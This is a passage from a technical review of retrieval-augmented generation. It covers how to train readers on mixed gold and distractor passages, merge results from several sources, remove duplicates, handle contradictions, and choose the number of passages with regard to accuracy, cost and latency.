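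A developer who doesn't know what share of the retrieved passages will be gold can vary that share during training. One model was trained on lists of 10 passages, with the number of gold passages randomly set to one, two or three for each question. It scored at most 2.3 points below the best model trained with a fixed number on each kind of list, and its average of 81.2 was slightly above the 80.9 of a model always trained with two. On TriviaQA, a model trained with 2, 5 or 10 gold passages among 25 averaged 89.7, while one always trained with 2 averaged 90.6. Varying the number and always using two are both reasonable, but training only on lists with a high share of gold passages is risky.

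### Adjusting attention at test time

Models trained with fewer gold passages become more selective. Given 3 gold passages among 60, the model trained with 1 gold passage among 10 put 21.8% of its attention on the gold passages in the ninth of its twelve decoder layers, compared with 11.3% for the model trained with 3 among 10. Setting the ratio of attention on gold passages and negatives by hand brought the models' scores closer together, so selectivity explains part of the difference.

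A working system doesn't know which passages are gold, but it can make the attention sharper or flatter without further training. If $w_i$ is the share of attention on passage i, the adjusted share is

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j w_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature T below 1 concentrates attention on the passages that already have the most, and a T above 1 spreads it more evenly. Neither changes the relative weights of the tokens within a passage. If one of 60 passages has 10% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, T = 0.5 raises that passage's share to 42%.

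Akimoto and colleagues chose T on half of the evaluation questions and measured the effect on the other half. Adjusting T improved models' performance on passage lists unlike those they were trained on, and models trained with few gold passages needed a higher T. The method requires labelled questions from the new setting and access to the model's internals. A T below 1 carries the same risk with hard negatives as scaling up the attention scores. The study tested only one size of Fusion-in-Decoder, so its scores and temperatures may not hold for models that read all passages in one prompt.

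### Choosing the negatives

Training on random negatives prepares a model poorly for real search results, as Yang and Seo showed with their extractive reader. *LongTraceRL* (2026) reports the same for training models to reason over long texts. It compared four sources of distracting documents, keeping the questions and gold passages fixed. Training with documents drawn at random from other questions' results gave the lowest score. Only about 1% of these documents mentioned anything from the chain of reasoning behind the answer, so the model could easily dismiss them.

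Negatives also differ between retrievers. Jin and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on passages from BM25, from e5 or from both, then tested it with BM25, e5, Contriever and BGE. Training on both gave the best results with all four retrievers. The model trained only on BM25's passages adapted better to Contriever than the one trained only on e5's, while the e5-trained model adapted better to BGE, which suggests that similar retrievers produce similar negatives.

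### Leaving out the gold passage

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model, here Llama 2 7B, to questions about a known collection. A fraction P of the training examples contain the gold document and several distractors, and the rest contain only distractors. The target is always the correct answer, preceded by reasoning that quotes the gold document.

With four distractor documents, the best P (the percentage of training questions that keep the document containing the answer) was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the test set. Removing that document forces the model to memorise the answer, which helps if users later ask about the same collection. If the collection changes often, memorised answers can become wrong.

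Training worked best with three distractors for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA. Training with the gold document alone gave poor results. Zhang and colleagues also report that training with distractors kept accuracy steadier when the number of test documents changed. But the best training lists had only two to four documents, and the method is designed for a collection the model has already trained on. The results are therefore weak evidence about lists of 50 passages from an unfamiliar collection.

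RAFT's benefit goes beyond teaching the model the expected style of answer. On HotpotQA, a model trained on the same questions without documents, then given documents in the test, scored 4.4, compared with 35.3 for RAFT. RAFT without the written reasoning scored 25.6.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Information Refinement Training of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied the usefulness of the text without needing any questions. Their method, InFO-RAG, takes 15 consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and gives the model the beginning of one of them to complete. The 15 sentences serve as the retrieved text, in three versions:

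- **Select and copy** (20% of training batches) includes the full target sentence, so the model only has to find it.
- **Correct and complete** (40%) masks or replaces some of the informative words in all the sentences.
- **Contextual stimulation** (40%) removes the target sentence, so the model has to rely on related text and its own knowledge.

Training on the first task alone lowered LLaMA-2 13B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 50.4% to 48.8%. On questions whose passages lacked the answer, accuracy fell from 6.2% to 0.1%. If the training passages always contain the answer, the model may stop using what it learned earlier. Training on all three tasks together raised overall accuracy to 54.0%.

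Xu and colleagues then tested the model with 1 to 10 passages on 500 questions from Natural Questions:

| Passages (k) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 38.8 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 52.0 | 50.2 |
| With InFO-RAG | 45.2 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 |

InFO-RAG was more accurate than the original model at every number of passages, but the original model's accuracy did not clearly decline as passages were added, so this result is not evidence that InFO-RAG prevents a decline. The paper measures robustness by the gap between a model's best and worst scores, as a share of the best. That gap shrank from 25% to 17%, mainly because the trained model did better with one passage. By this measure, a model that gained nothing from extra passages would count as perfectly robust.

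In another test, the researchers changed the share of passages that contained the answer:

| Share with the answer | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 88.1 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 77.6 | 69.7 | 42.4 |
| With InFO-RAG | 90.3 | 83.7 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 51.0 |

When 20% to 100% of the passages are useful, InFO-RAG training raises the model's score by only 1 to 2 points, which is within sampling error for 500 questions. The gain is almost 9 points when none of the passages are useful, so on this test set the training mainly helped the model answer when the search had failed.

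### A fixed or a varying count

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the number of passages should vary during training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with either a fixed number of passages (10, 20 or 40) or a varying number (0 to 40 or 20 to 40). Forty was about the most that fit in the model's input. On Natural Questions, the model trained with a fixed 40 passages did best across the numbers of passages used in testing.

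Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, found that including short lists helped. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their rewards. The rewards covered correct answers, correct citations and the required format. All the gold passages were always present, so only the number of distractors changed. These are the F1 scores for answers on MuSiQue:

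| Training lists | Tested with up to 18 distractors | Tested with gold passages only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.9 | 41.2 |
| Always the longest | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| Lengths spread evenly | 44.7 | 61.1 |
| Half shortest, half longest | 47.2 | 65.1 |

Including short lists even improved the results on long ones. When the lengths were evenly spread, sorting the examples from short to long gave nearly the same scores as shuffling them.

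Differences in training method may explain the disagreement. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts earn the same reward, which is more likely when the question is too hard. Short lists make it more likely that at least one attempt succeeds. Jin and colleagues' supervised training gives the model the correct answer every time, so it can learn from long lists from the start. Their varying lists also contained fewer passages in total. Neither study tested a half-and-half mixture in supervised training, so a developer would benefit from comparing that mixture with a fixed maximum.

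### Whether strong models still need this training

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, argue that elaborate training against poor passages matters less as models improve. They trained models with one passage per question, chosen in various ways, and tested them with the top five. One of the more complex methods, IRM, also penalised the model for performing unevenly across different kinds of passages. The table gives average exact match over four test sets:

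| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 | 33.0 |
| Gold passage, or the top-ranked if none | 39.3 | 46.0 | 40.8 |
| Top-ranked passage | 41.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 |
| Random choice from the retrieved passages | 41.1 | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 | 40.6 |

IRM beat the best simple method by 5 points on Llama 2, but it did worse than the top-ranked passage alone on the two newer models. This supports the case against complex methods. The newer models still benefited from training, since the simplest methods raised Llama 3 by 14 points and Qwen by 8. The study also trained models with up to 72 billion parameters. The choice of passage made little difference for these models, but the study doesn't report their scores without this training.

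*DACL-RAG* (2025) found much the same with Llama 3 8B. Average exact match was 45.9 without training, 50.9 after training on gold passages only, and 55.7 after training on the top five retrieved passages. Training with RetRobust, which mixes relevant and irrelevant passages, gave 55.9, so training on ordinary search results helped almost as much. Training on the top five raised F1 by 6.5 points, compared with 9.8 for exact match, so some of the exact-match gain probably came from giving answers in the expected form.

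Learning the correct format also accounts for much of the improvement in *RAG-RL*. When Huang and colleagues rewarded only correct formatting, a combined score for answers and citations on MuSiQue rose from 25.6 to 41.8. The full set of rewards raised it to 54.5, a substantial further gain, though the model had only 7 billion parameters.

Cao and colleagues found GPT-5 and its contemporaries fairly robust without special training, so the strongest current models have less room to improve. None of the studies with untrained baselines covers a frontier model from 2026. Simple training on retrieved passages is likely to be worthwhile for a small open model. The developer of a frontier model should first check whether accuracy falls with more passages and whether a better prompt fixes it.

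### A recipe for 5 to 50 passages

Suppose a developer has 12,000 questions with known answers and an open model that must work with 5 to 50 passages. The following recipe is a starting point based on these studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

**Build the lists.** The developer retrieves the top 50 passages for each question, using the production retriever for most questions and a second retriever for about a quarter. Each question then goes into one of four groups:

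| Passages per example | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Half the examples have the maximum of 50 passages, in line with Jin and colleagues' result, and the rest train the model on shorter lists. The set contains 370,000 passages, compared with 600,000 if every example had 50. The examples can be shuffled and need no special order.

Training examples should keep the natural share of gold passages, so that the model trains on the same mixture it will see in use. Taking the top passages from each retrieved list does this. A question might have two gold passages in its top 5 and three in its top 50, so the share falls from 40% to 6%. The negatives are the other passages the retriever ranked in the top 5 or top 50.

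**Examples that lack the gold passage still need a training target.** If answer recall is 70% at 5 passages, 76% at 10, 82% at 20 and 87% at 50, about 2,200 of the examples will lack the answer. In RAFT's terms, P (the share of examples that include the gold passage) is then about 82%. If answers must come from the collection, the target for the examples without the answer should be a fixed reply such as "not found". If the model may use its own knowledge, the target can be the correct answer, but this may teach the model to guess.

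If response time allows, the developer can also train the model to reason briefly before it answers. Jin and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write explanations of which passages were useful, and training on these explanations improved accuracy further. The developer should discard any explanation that ends in a wrong answer.

**Train two comparison models.** One always receives 50 passages. The other trains on the questions and answers without passages, to measure how much of the gain comes from learning the answer format. The results on 2,000 new questions might look like this (invented figures):

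| Reader | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54 | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| Trained without passages | 57 | 60 | 59 | 55 |
| Trained with 50 | 58 | 63 | 65 | 66 |
| Trained on the mixture | 62 | 65 | 66 | 65 |

The standard error of a difference here is about 1.1 points by Wang's rule of thumb. Training on the mixture is clearly better than fixed training at 5 passages and no different at 50, so it is the better choice for this system. Format explains 2 or 3 points of the improvement.

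Several further checks can reveal faults that these averages hide:

- **Use of long lists.** On questions whose gold passage is already in the top 5, accuracy should fall less between 5 and 50 passages than it did before training.
- **Reliance on the passages.** Removing the gold passages should lower accuracy. If it barely does, the curve may be flat because the model is ignoring what it receives.
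- **Failed searches.** The developer should count wrong answers and "not found" replies separately on questions with no gold passage. Joren and colleagues' attempt to train abstention made one model abstain less.
- **A new retriever.** A large drop with a retriever absent from training suggests that the model has learned to reject only one kind of negative.
- **Other abilities.** A general test without passages can reveal whether the training damaged anything else. InFO-RAG passed this check, with LLaMA-2 13B scoring 54.3 on MMLU after training and 54.8 before.

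## Drawing passages from several sources

Most of the experiments so far took all their passages from one collection, usually Wikipedia. A working system may search several, such as an encyclopedia, the web, scientific papers and a company database. *W-RAG* (2026), which concerns document writing in companies, points out that such collections differ in authority, structure and language. The operator then has to divide the k places among the sources as well as choose k. There are four common ways to do this:

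| Method | Example with k = 12 and three sources | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled ranking | The 12 highest-ranked passages from any source | One source can take every place |
| Fixed quota | 6 from the encyclopedia, 4 from papers, 2 from the database | A source keeps its places on questions it cannot answer |
| One source per question | 12 from the source that a model picks | A wrong pick loses the answer |
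| k from every source | 12 from each, 36 in all | The reader receives three times as many passages |

### Merging rankings

Ranking passages from several sources together requires scores on a common scale, which different retrievers do not provide. BM25 scores have no upper limit, while a dense retriever's similarity scores lie between −1 and 1, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Using one dense retriever for every source does not fully solve the problem. According to *OmniRetrieval* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the vectors tend to cluster by type of source, so the search can favour text that resembles the question in form over text that answers it.

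Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only the ranks. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, gave each document d the score

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

where the sum runs over the ranked lists r. They chose the constant 60 in a pilot test, in which any value from 10 to 100 worked about equally well.

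In this invented example, BM25 and a dense retriever both search Wikipedia for the body of water between England and Ireland:

| Passage | BM25 score (rank) | Dense score (rank) | Sum of scores | Rank fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Cycling | 24.0 (1) | 0.31 (40) | 24.31 | 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 |
| North Channel | 20.0 (3) | 0.70 (5) | 20.70 | 1/63 + 1/65 = 0.0313 |
| Irish Sea | 19.0 (4) | 0.84 (1) | 19.84 | 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.0320 |

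Adding the raw scores keeps BM25's order, with British Cycling first. Rank fusion puts the Irish Sea first because both retrievers rank it near the top. In Cormack and colleagues' tests, fusion beat the best single system by 4% to 5% on average.

Those systems all ranked the same documents. When the lists come from separate collections, no passage appears in more than one list, so the top passage of each list scores 1/61, the second of each scores 1/62, and so on. Rank fusion then alternates between the sources and gives each an equal share of the places, even if one has nothing on the subject.

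If equal shares don't suit the sources, the operator can set unequal ones. *Retail Product Search* (2026) describes live tests at the retailer Target, where keyword search and vector search returned largely different products. Giving each search an adjustable share of the places in the results worked better than rank fusion, though the tests measured shoppers' behaviour, not the quality of answers.

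Using one reranker for all sources is more flexible. It scores every candidate against the question, so a source can supply ten passages for one question and none for the next. The rankings from several rerankers can be combined by rank fusion, since they all cover the same candidates. In *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes a system for biomedical questions, rank fusion consistently worked better than a weighted sum of the rerankers' scores.

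Merging can also push out good passages when the final number stays fixed. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, fused the results for a support question with those for a reworded version of it. On average, the two lists shared only one to three of their top ten results, depending on the instructions for rewording. With one of the three ways of rewording, and the final list kept at ten, the share of questions for which the list included the right article fell from 51.3% to 47.8% (from 59 to 55 of 115 questions). This drop could be chance, but the share also fell with the other two ways of rewording.

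Medrano and colleagues blame near-duplicates and conflicting guidance for displacing useful evidence. Alternating between two ranked lists would have much the same effect, because each list fills only about half the places and an article that the original search ranked eighth can drop out. Hits in the top three rose slightly, which fits this explanation. Adding a second collection would displace passages in the same way.

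### Quotas for text, tables and databases

*UniK-QA* (Oğuz, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an early system with a fixed quota, combined Wikipedia text, Wikipedia tables and knowledge bases, which are databases of facts about people, places and things. It turned each fact into a line of text, such as "Star Wars Episode I cast member Natalie Portman", and packed these lines into passages of up to 100 tokens. It ranked text and tables together and gave the knowledge base its own quota.

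The reader was a Fusion-in-Decoder model that always received 100 passages. The researchers chose the quota that gave the highest answer recall on a development set. It was 10 passages for Natural Questions, but 30 or 40 for WebQuestions, a test built around the knowledge base Freebase. These are the exact-match scores:

| Sources | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.0 | 50.6 | 64.0 |
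| Knowledge base | 27.9 | 55.6 | 35.4 |
| Text and tables | 54.1 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Text, tables and knowledge base | 54.0 | 57.8 | 64.1 |

Tables added 5 points on Natural Questions, where about a quarter of the questions have answers in Wikipedia tables. The knowledge base added more than 7 points on WebQuestions but nothing on the other two datasets. On Natural Questions, it raised answer recall at 100 from 92.2% to 92.8% but lowered recall at 20 from 85.0% to 83.4%, so some of its passages pushed ones containing the answer out of the top 20.

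Oğuz and colleagues also checked whether training on tables had produced a better reader. Given only text, the model trained on text and tables scored 48.7 on Natural Questions, about the same as the text-only model. The gain therefore came from the content of the tables.

### Choosing a source for each question

Turning a database into lines of text makes it hard to count rows or combine tables. Baek and colleagues instead have a language model choose the source and write a query in that source's own language, such as SQL for a relational database. Their test covers 309 sources, most of them databases. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

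| Method | Correct source | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled index of everything as text | 31.0 | 23.0 |
| One source per question | 64.9 | 42.1 |
| Up to three sources, then a selection from the results | 68.6 | 46.6 |
| Correct source supplied | 100 | 62.5 |

Trying several sources helps because the model gets results from each before choosing one. Searching the pooled index was easier in one respect, because the index held a reduced set of facts that was certain to include the necessary ones. However, it returned only three items per question, and a longer list might have worked better.

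Adding candidate sources also makes selection harder. Qwen3.5 27B selected the correct source 67.5% of the time from up to three candidates and 62.8% of the time from up to ten. Retrieval accuracy still rose, because the longer list included the correct source more often. These scores measure retrieval, so the effect on final answers could be smaller or larger.

### Separating the source from the count

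Comparisons of sources often have a flaw: adding a source also adds passages. In this invented example, an operator adds scientific papers to a system that uses an encyclopedia:

| Passages given to the reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 from the encyclopedia | 50% |
| 10 from the encyclopedia and 10 from papers | 55% |
| 20 from the encyclopedia | 54% |
| 5 from the encyclopedia and 5 from papers | 51% |

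The papers add only 1 point when the total number of passages is held at either 10 or 20. They seem to add 5 when their passages increase the total by ten, but ten more encyclopedia passages would have added 4. A test of a new source should therefore keep the total the same with and without it. As in any test of the passage count, the other settings should stay the same too, including the number of candidates sent to any reranker.

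Lyu and colleagues' results for CompactDS allow such a comparison. They tested twelve sources separately and then together, always giving Llama 3.1 8B three passages. The sources include web pages, educational text, books, mathematics, academic papers, computer code, forums and two versions of Wikipedia:

| Test | No passages | Best single source | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and technology | 60.2 | 63.5 (mathematics) | 64.6 |
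| MMLU, humanities | 72.0 | 75.7 (educational text) | 76.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.7 | 82.8 (web pages) | 84.3 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 68.9 | 75.2 (educational text) | 75.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 47.4 (educational text) | 47.7 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 58.0 (mathematics) | 58.9 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 52.7 (mathematics) | 50.3 |
| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 35.3 (educational text) | 26.7 |
| GPQA, biology | 47.4 | 53.8 (Wikipedia) | 44.9 |
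| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 28.4 (academic papers) | 26.8 |
| Average | 48.3 | 51.6 (mathematics) | 52.2 |

The full collection beat the best single source, mathematics, by only 0.6 points on average. The gap may be 0.9, because the mathematics score matches the one the paper gives elsewhere for an exact search, while the full collection used an approximate search. With the approximate search, mathematics scored 50.7, below educational text at 51.3. CompactDS's best average without a language-model reranker was 55.1. Besides the full collection, that score depends on using ten passages instead of three, which added 1.6 points, and a more accurate second search stage, which added 1.3.

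The averages suggest that combining the sources works about as well as knowing in advance which one is best. This is a more modest claim than Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that diversity of sources is critical, but it is still useful, since the twelve single sources averaged only 49.4. *Retrieval-based Language Models Using a Multi-domain Datastore* reports a similar result for text prediction, where a mixed collection did as well as or better than one from the same field as the test.

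On MATH and GPQA, a well-chosen single source did better than the full collection. Some of this is luck, because the table shows the best of twelve results and GPQA has only 448 questions across its three subjects. A source's size was a poor guide to its value. Mathematics had a higher average than web pages, even though it made up less than 2% of CompactDS's passages and web pages made up almost half.

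When sources were removed one at a time, the average fell from 52.2 to 51.0 without mathematics and rose to 53.0 without one of the collections of academic papers. Removing either version of Wikipedia did not change the average, but the other version was still there, so this doesn't show whether Wikipedia helped. To learn what overlapping sources contribute, the operator has to remove all the copies together.

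Lyu and colleagues also tested adding Google results while keeping the number of candidates fixed. A reranker chose ten passages from either 1,000 CompactDS candidates or 900 of those plus 100 Google results. With the Google results, scores rose from 53.1 to 53.5 on MMLU Pro, from 55.9 to 56.4 on MATH and from 32.4 to 33.0 on GPQA. All three gains are well within sampling error.

### A larger collection with the same number of passages

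A source can also grow without taking any more places in the prompt. Ning and colleagues enlarged their web collection from 22 million documents to 264 million, in twelve steps, and always gave the reader eight passages. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

| Reader (parameters) | 22 million documents | 2 times as many | 5 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.7 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 25.1 |
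| 1.7 billion | 23.7 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| 4 billion | 28.5 | 32.3 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| 8 billion | 30.2 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 35.8 |
| 14 billion | 32.5 | 34.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 |

With a collection twice the original size, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter model did with the original collection. Most of the benefit came by the time the collection was five times its original size, and the gain from each further increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Over the whole range of sizes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved by 11 points on TriviaQA but by only about 1 point on WebQuestions.

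The gains came from the eight passages containing the correct answer more often as the collection grew. Ning and colleagues measured how well each model used the passages by dividing the share of previously missed questions it now answered correctly by the share of questions whose passages contained the answer. This ratio stayed roughly constant for each model and peaked at about 42%.

All 264 million documents came from one web crawl, which the researchers divided almost at random, so each step added more of the same kind of material. A different kind of source could still help after the gains from more web pages fade, as tables did in Oğuz and colleagues' system.

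### Duplicates

*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that keyword and dense searches often find the same document, so the list of retrieved passages contains duplicates before any clean-up. Collections can also overlap, as the two versions of Wikipedia in CompactDS do.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested whether copies are useful to a reader. They used questions about invented events, which models could almost never answer without documents. GPT-4o had already answered each question correctly from each of its documents alone. The test then gave other models exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents of different genres, such as a news report and a blog post. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,900 questions:

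| Number of documents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| Paraphrases | 66.9 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Different genres | 72.6 | 80.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 87.8 |

Copies of the same document added nothing, while five different documents added 15 points. The other three models gained 11 to 24 points from different documents. Llama also did better with different documents on 252 questions whose documents did not contain the answer's wording, scoring 64.7% with five different documents and 42.9% with five copies.

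Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of genres. It probably also comes from having more documents, since a longer list of different documents is more likely to include one that states the fact clearly. The same model scored 84.6% with a single encyclopedia article and 61.9% with a single social media post. With five genres together, it scored only about 3 points higher than with the encyclopedia article, though on a somewhat different set of questions. Giving the model five separate encyclopedia articles would help show how much the variety of genres contributes.

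Either explanation is a reason to avoid duplicates. If a copy adds nothing, five documents with one duplicate should score about the same as four documents, 86.5% instead of 87.8%. With three copies of one document, the score would be about 83.8%. The operator should remove duplicates after merging the sources but before cutting the list to k, so that the next-ranked passages can fill the empty places. Matching document numbers will miss the same article in two collections, so the operator has to compare the text as well.

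### Contradictions

Duplicate passages may do more harm when sources disagree. Ross and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating one source's claim influenced models as strongly as agreement among several sources. Three copies of an outdated page might therefore outweigh one correct page.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) divides contradictions between documents into factual errors, changes over time and differences of opinion. The best response depends on the type. If a company has extended its warranty from two years to three, the model should give the current figure, but if two critics disagree about a film, it should probably report both views. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) scores models on whether their responses suit the type of conflict.

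An operator who controls the collection can check it for contradictions before anyone asks a question. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, 2026) describes a system in which a language model compares each new passage with similar ones already in the collection, and a person resolves any conflict before the passage goes in. On documents with contradictory revisions, this reduced the share of affected questions with contaminated passages from 85% to 18%. Answers were also 11.6 points more accurate with a reranker that judged the candidate passages as a list than with one that scored each passage separately.

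The check found 78.7% of the contradictions between pairs of passages from PDF files, and 67.4% of a set of real contradictions in Wikipedia. It also requires someone who knows which version is right, which is realistic for a company's manuals but not for the open web. For contradictions that remain, Zahweh's system compares the top-ranked passages when a question comes in and shows a warning beside the answer.

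Labeling each passage with its source may not be enough for a model to resolve conflicts between passages. Ross and colleagues describe earlier research in which models relied mainly on a document's relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of its credibility, such as its source.

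## Choosing the number of passages and deciding whether to search again

The simplest policy is to use the same number of passages for every question. A method that adjusts the number for each question is worth using only if it outperforms a well-chosen fixed number, so an operator should find that number first.

### A fixed count

The operator runs the system with several counts on held-out questions and picks the smallest count whose accuracy is within sampling error of the best. In this invented example with 2,000 questions, k = 100 scored highest, and each range is the 95% confidence interval for the difference from it:

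| k | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 62.0 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Difference | −5.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | – |
| Range | −7.0 to −3.0 | −4.1 to −0.3 | −2.8 to 0.8 | −1.8 to 1.4 | – |

The ranges for 5 and 10 passages exclude zero, so the rule selects 20. With only 500 questions, the ranges would be twice as wide and the rule would select 10. A small test therefore makes small passage counts look safer than they are. To avoid this, the operator can set the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the whole range to stay within that limit. If the limit is 2 points, the operator would need 50 passages here, or more test questions to narrow the range for 20.

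The best number of passages can also differ by type of question. In *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) gave GPT-4o the top-ranked passages up to a fixed number of tokens. They used three familiar test sets and HoloBench, whose questions, such as which colleges in California have over 10,000 students, require collecting many facts. They varied how much of HoloBench's 100,000 tokens of text was relevant to the question.

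| Token budget | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 91 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 59 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 61 | 70 | 76 | 74 | 73 |
| HoloBench, 5,000 tokens relevant | 7 | 26 | 42 | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| HoloBench, 50,000 tokens relevant | 5 | 12 | 21 | 23 | 28 | 35 |

Each row covers 100 questions or fewer, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large differences are still informative. On TriviaQA, 1,000 tokens were enough, while HotpotQA scores rose 15 points between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Scores in the last row were still rising at 50,000. If most of a service's users ask trivia questions, an average over all questions will favour a small number of passages and hide poor results on list questions, so the operator should repeat the comparison for each common type of question.

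### The cost of an extra correct answer

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November 2026, gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day with this model. Each passage has 100 words, or about 150 tokens. The instructions and the question take 200 tokens, and the answer takes 50. The accuracies are those of the example above, plus an assumed 45% without passages:

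| k | Input tokens per question | Cost per day | Correct answers per day | Cost per extra correct answer, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | $36 | 4,500 | – |
| 5 | 950 | $96 | 6,200 | $0.04 |
| 20 | 3,200 | $276 | 6,600 | $0.45 |
| 100 | 15,200 | $1,236 | 6,700 | $9.60 |

If each wrong answer leads to a support call that costs $5, going from 5 to 20 passages pays for itself, but going from 20 to 100 does not, because it costs about $9.60 per extra correct answer. Comparing 100 passages directly with 5 would hide this, since the average cost over both steps is $2.28 per extra correct answer. The $9.60 is uncertain because the change in accuracy from 20 to 100 passages could be anything from a small loss to a gain of 2.8 points. With a gain of 2.8 points, each extra correct answer would cost $3.43, which is less than the support call.

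A cheaper model makes long lists of passages easier to justify. In October 2025, Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5. At those prices, every cost in the table would fall to an eighth, though the accuracies would probably change too. Lengthening the passages to 256 words would instead multiply the cost of the retrieved text by about 2.6.

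Reasoning can cost more than the passages. If Fable 5.2 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question, this adds $400 a day, however many passages it reads. Going from 5 to 20 passages still adds $180, or more if the longer list also makes the model reason for longer.

### Delay and caching

Hoffer and colleagues found that going from 5 to 20 passages delayed the first word of the answer by 42 milliseconds, and going from 20 to 100 delayed it by another 415. Users would hardly notice the first delay but might notice the second. For comparison, a 50-token answer takes about 1.8 seconds to write at the 28 tokens a second they recorded.

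Prompt caching reduces cost and delay when prompts begin with exactly the same text. The provider stores the model's internal vectors for that text and reuses them for later prompts. Retrieved passages usually differ from one question to the next, so an ordinary question-answering service can reuse only its fixed instructions, which should come first in the prompt.

Caching helps much more when users ask follow-up questions about the same passages. In October 2025, Anthropic charged $1.25 per million tokens for Haiku 4.5 to write to a cache that lasts five minutes, $2 for one that lasts an hour, and $0.10 to read from either. A list of 100 passages has about 15,000 tokens. Four questions about it would cost $0.060 in input without caching and $0.023 with the five-minute cache, not counting the questions themselves. If no follow-up question arrives within five minutes, that cache makes the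 passages 25% more expensive. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read from the cache, a fortieth of the ordinary input price.

The savings depend on keeping the passages in the same order. If each follow-up question triggers a new search that reorders the passages, the new prompt matches the stored one only up to the first changed passage.

### Cutting the list at the largest gap

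A system can also set k separately for each question. Taguchi and colleagues' method, Adaptive-k, looks for a sharp drop in the retriever's similarity scores:

1. Score every passage against the question and sort the scores from high to low.
2. Subtract each score from the one before it.
3. Cut the list at the largest difference, ignoring the lowest-scoring tenth of the passages.
4. Add the next five passages, in case the cut came too early.

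If the scores are 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.61, 0.60 and continue to fall in small steps, the largest drop comes after the third passage. The reader then receives eight passages. The method needs no training or extra calls to the language model.

The table compares it with fixed budgets for GPT-4o. The first two columns of results average TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the last two average HoloBench with four different amounts of relevant text:

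| Method | Factual questions: score | Input tokens | HoloBench: score | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1,000 tokens | 72.0 | 831 | 19.0 | 1,003 |
| Fixed, 10,000 tokens | 78.0 | 7,772 | 34.6 | 8,201 |
| Fixed, 25,000 tokens | 77.0 | 19,400 | 38.6 | 20,128 |
| Largest gap | 73.3 | 934 | 37.3 | 27,573 |

Taguchi and colleagues emphasise that the method used 99% fewer tokens on factual questions than a prompt with the full text of about 110,000 tokens. But a fixed budget of 1,000 tokens saves as much and scores about the same. On HoloBench, a fixed budget of 25,000 tokens scored slightly higher than the method and used fewer tokens. The method's advantage is that it distinguishes the two kinds of question without tuning. It retrieved about 30 times as much text for HoloBench questions as for factual ones, and it found roughly 70% of the relevant text whether that text was 5% or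 50% of the total.

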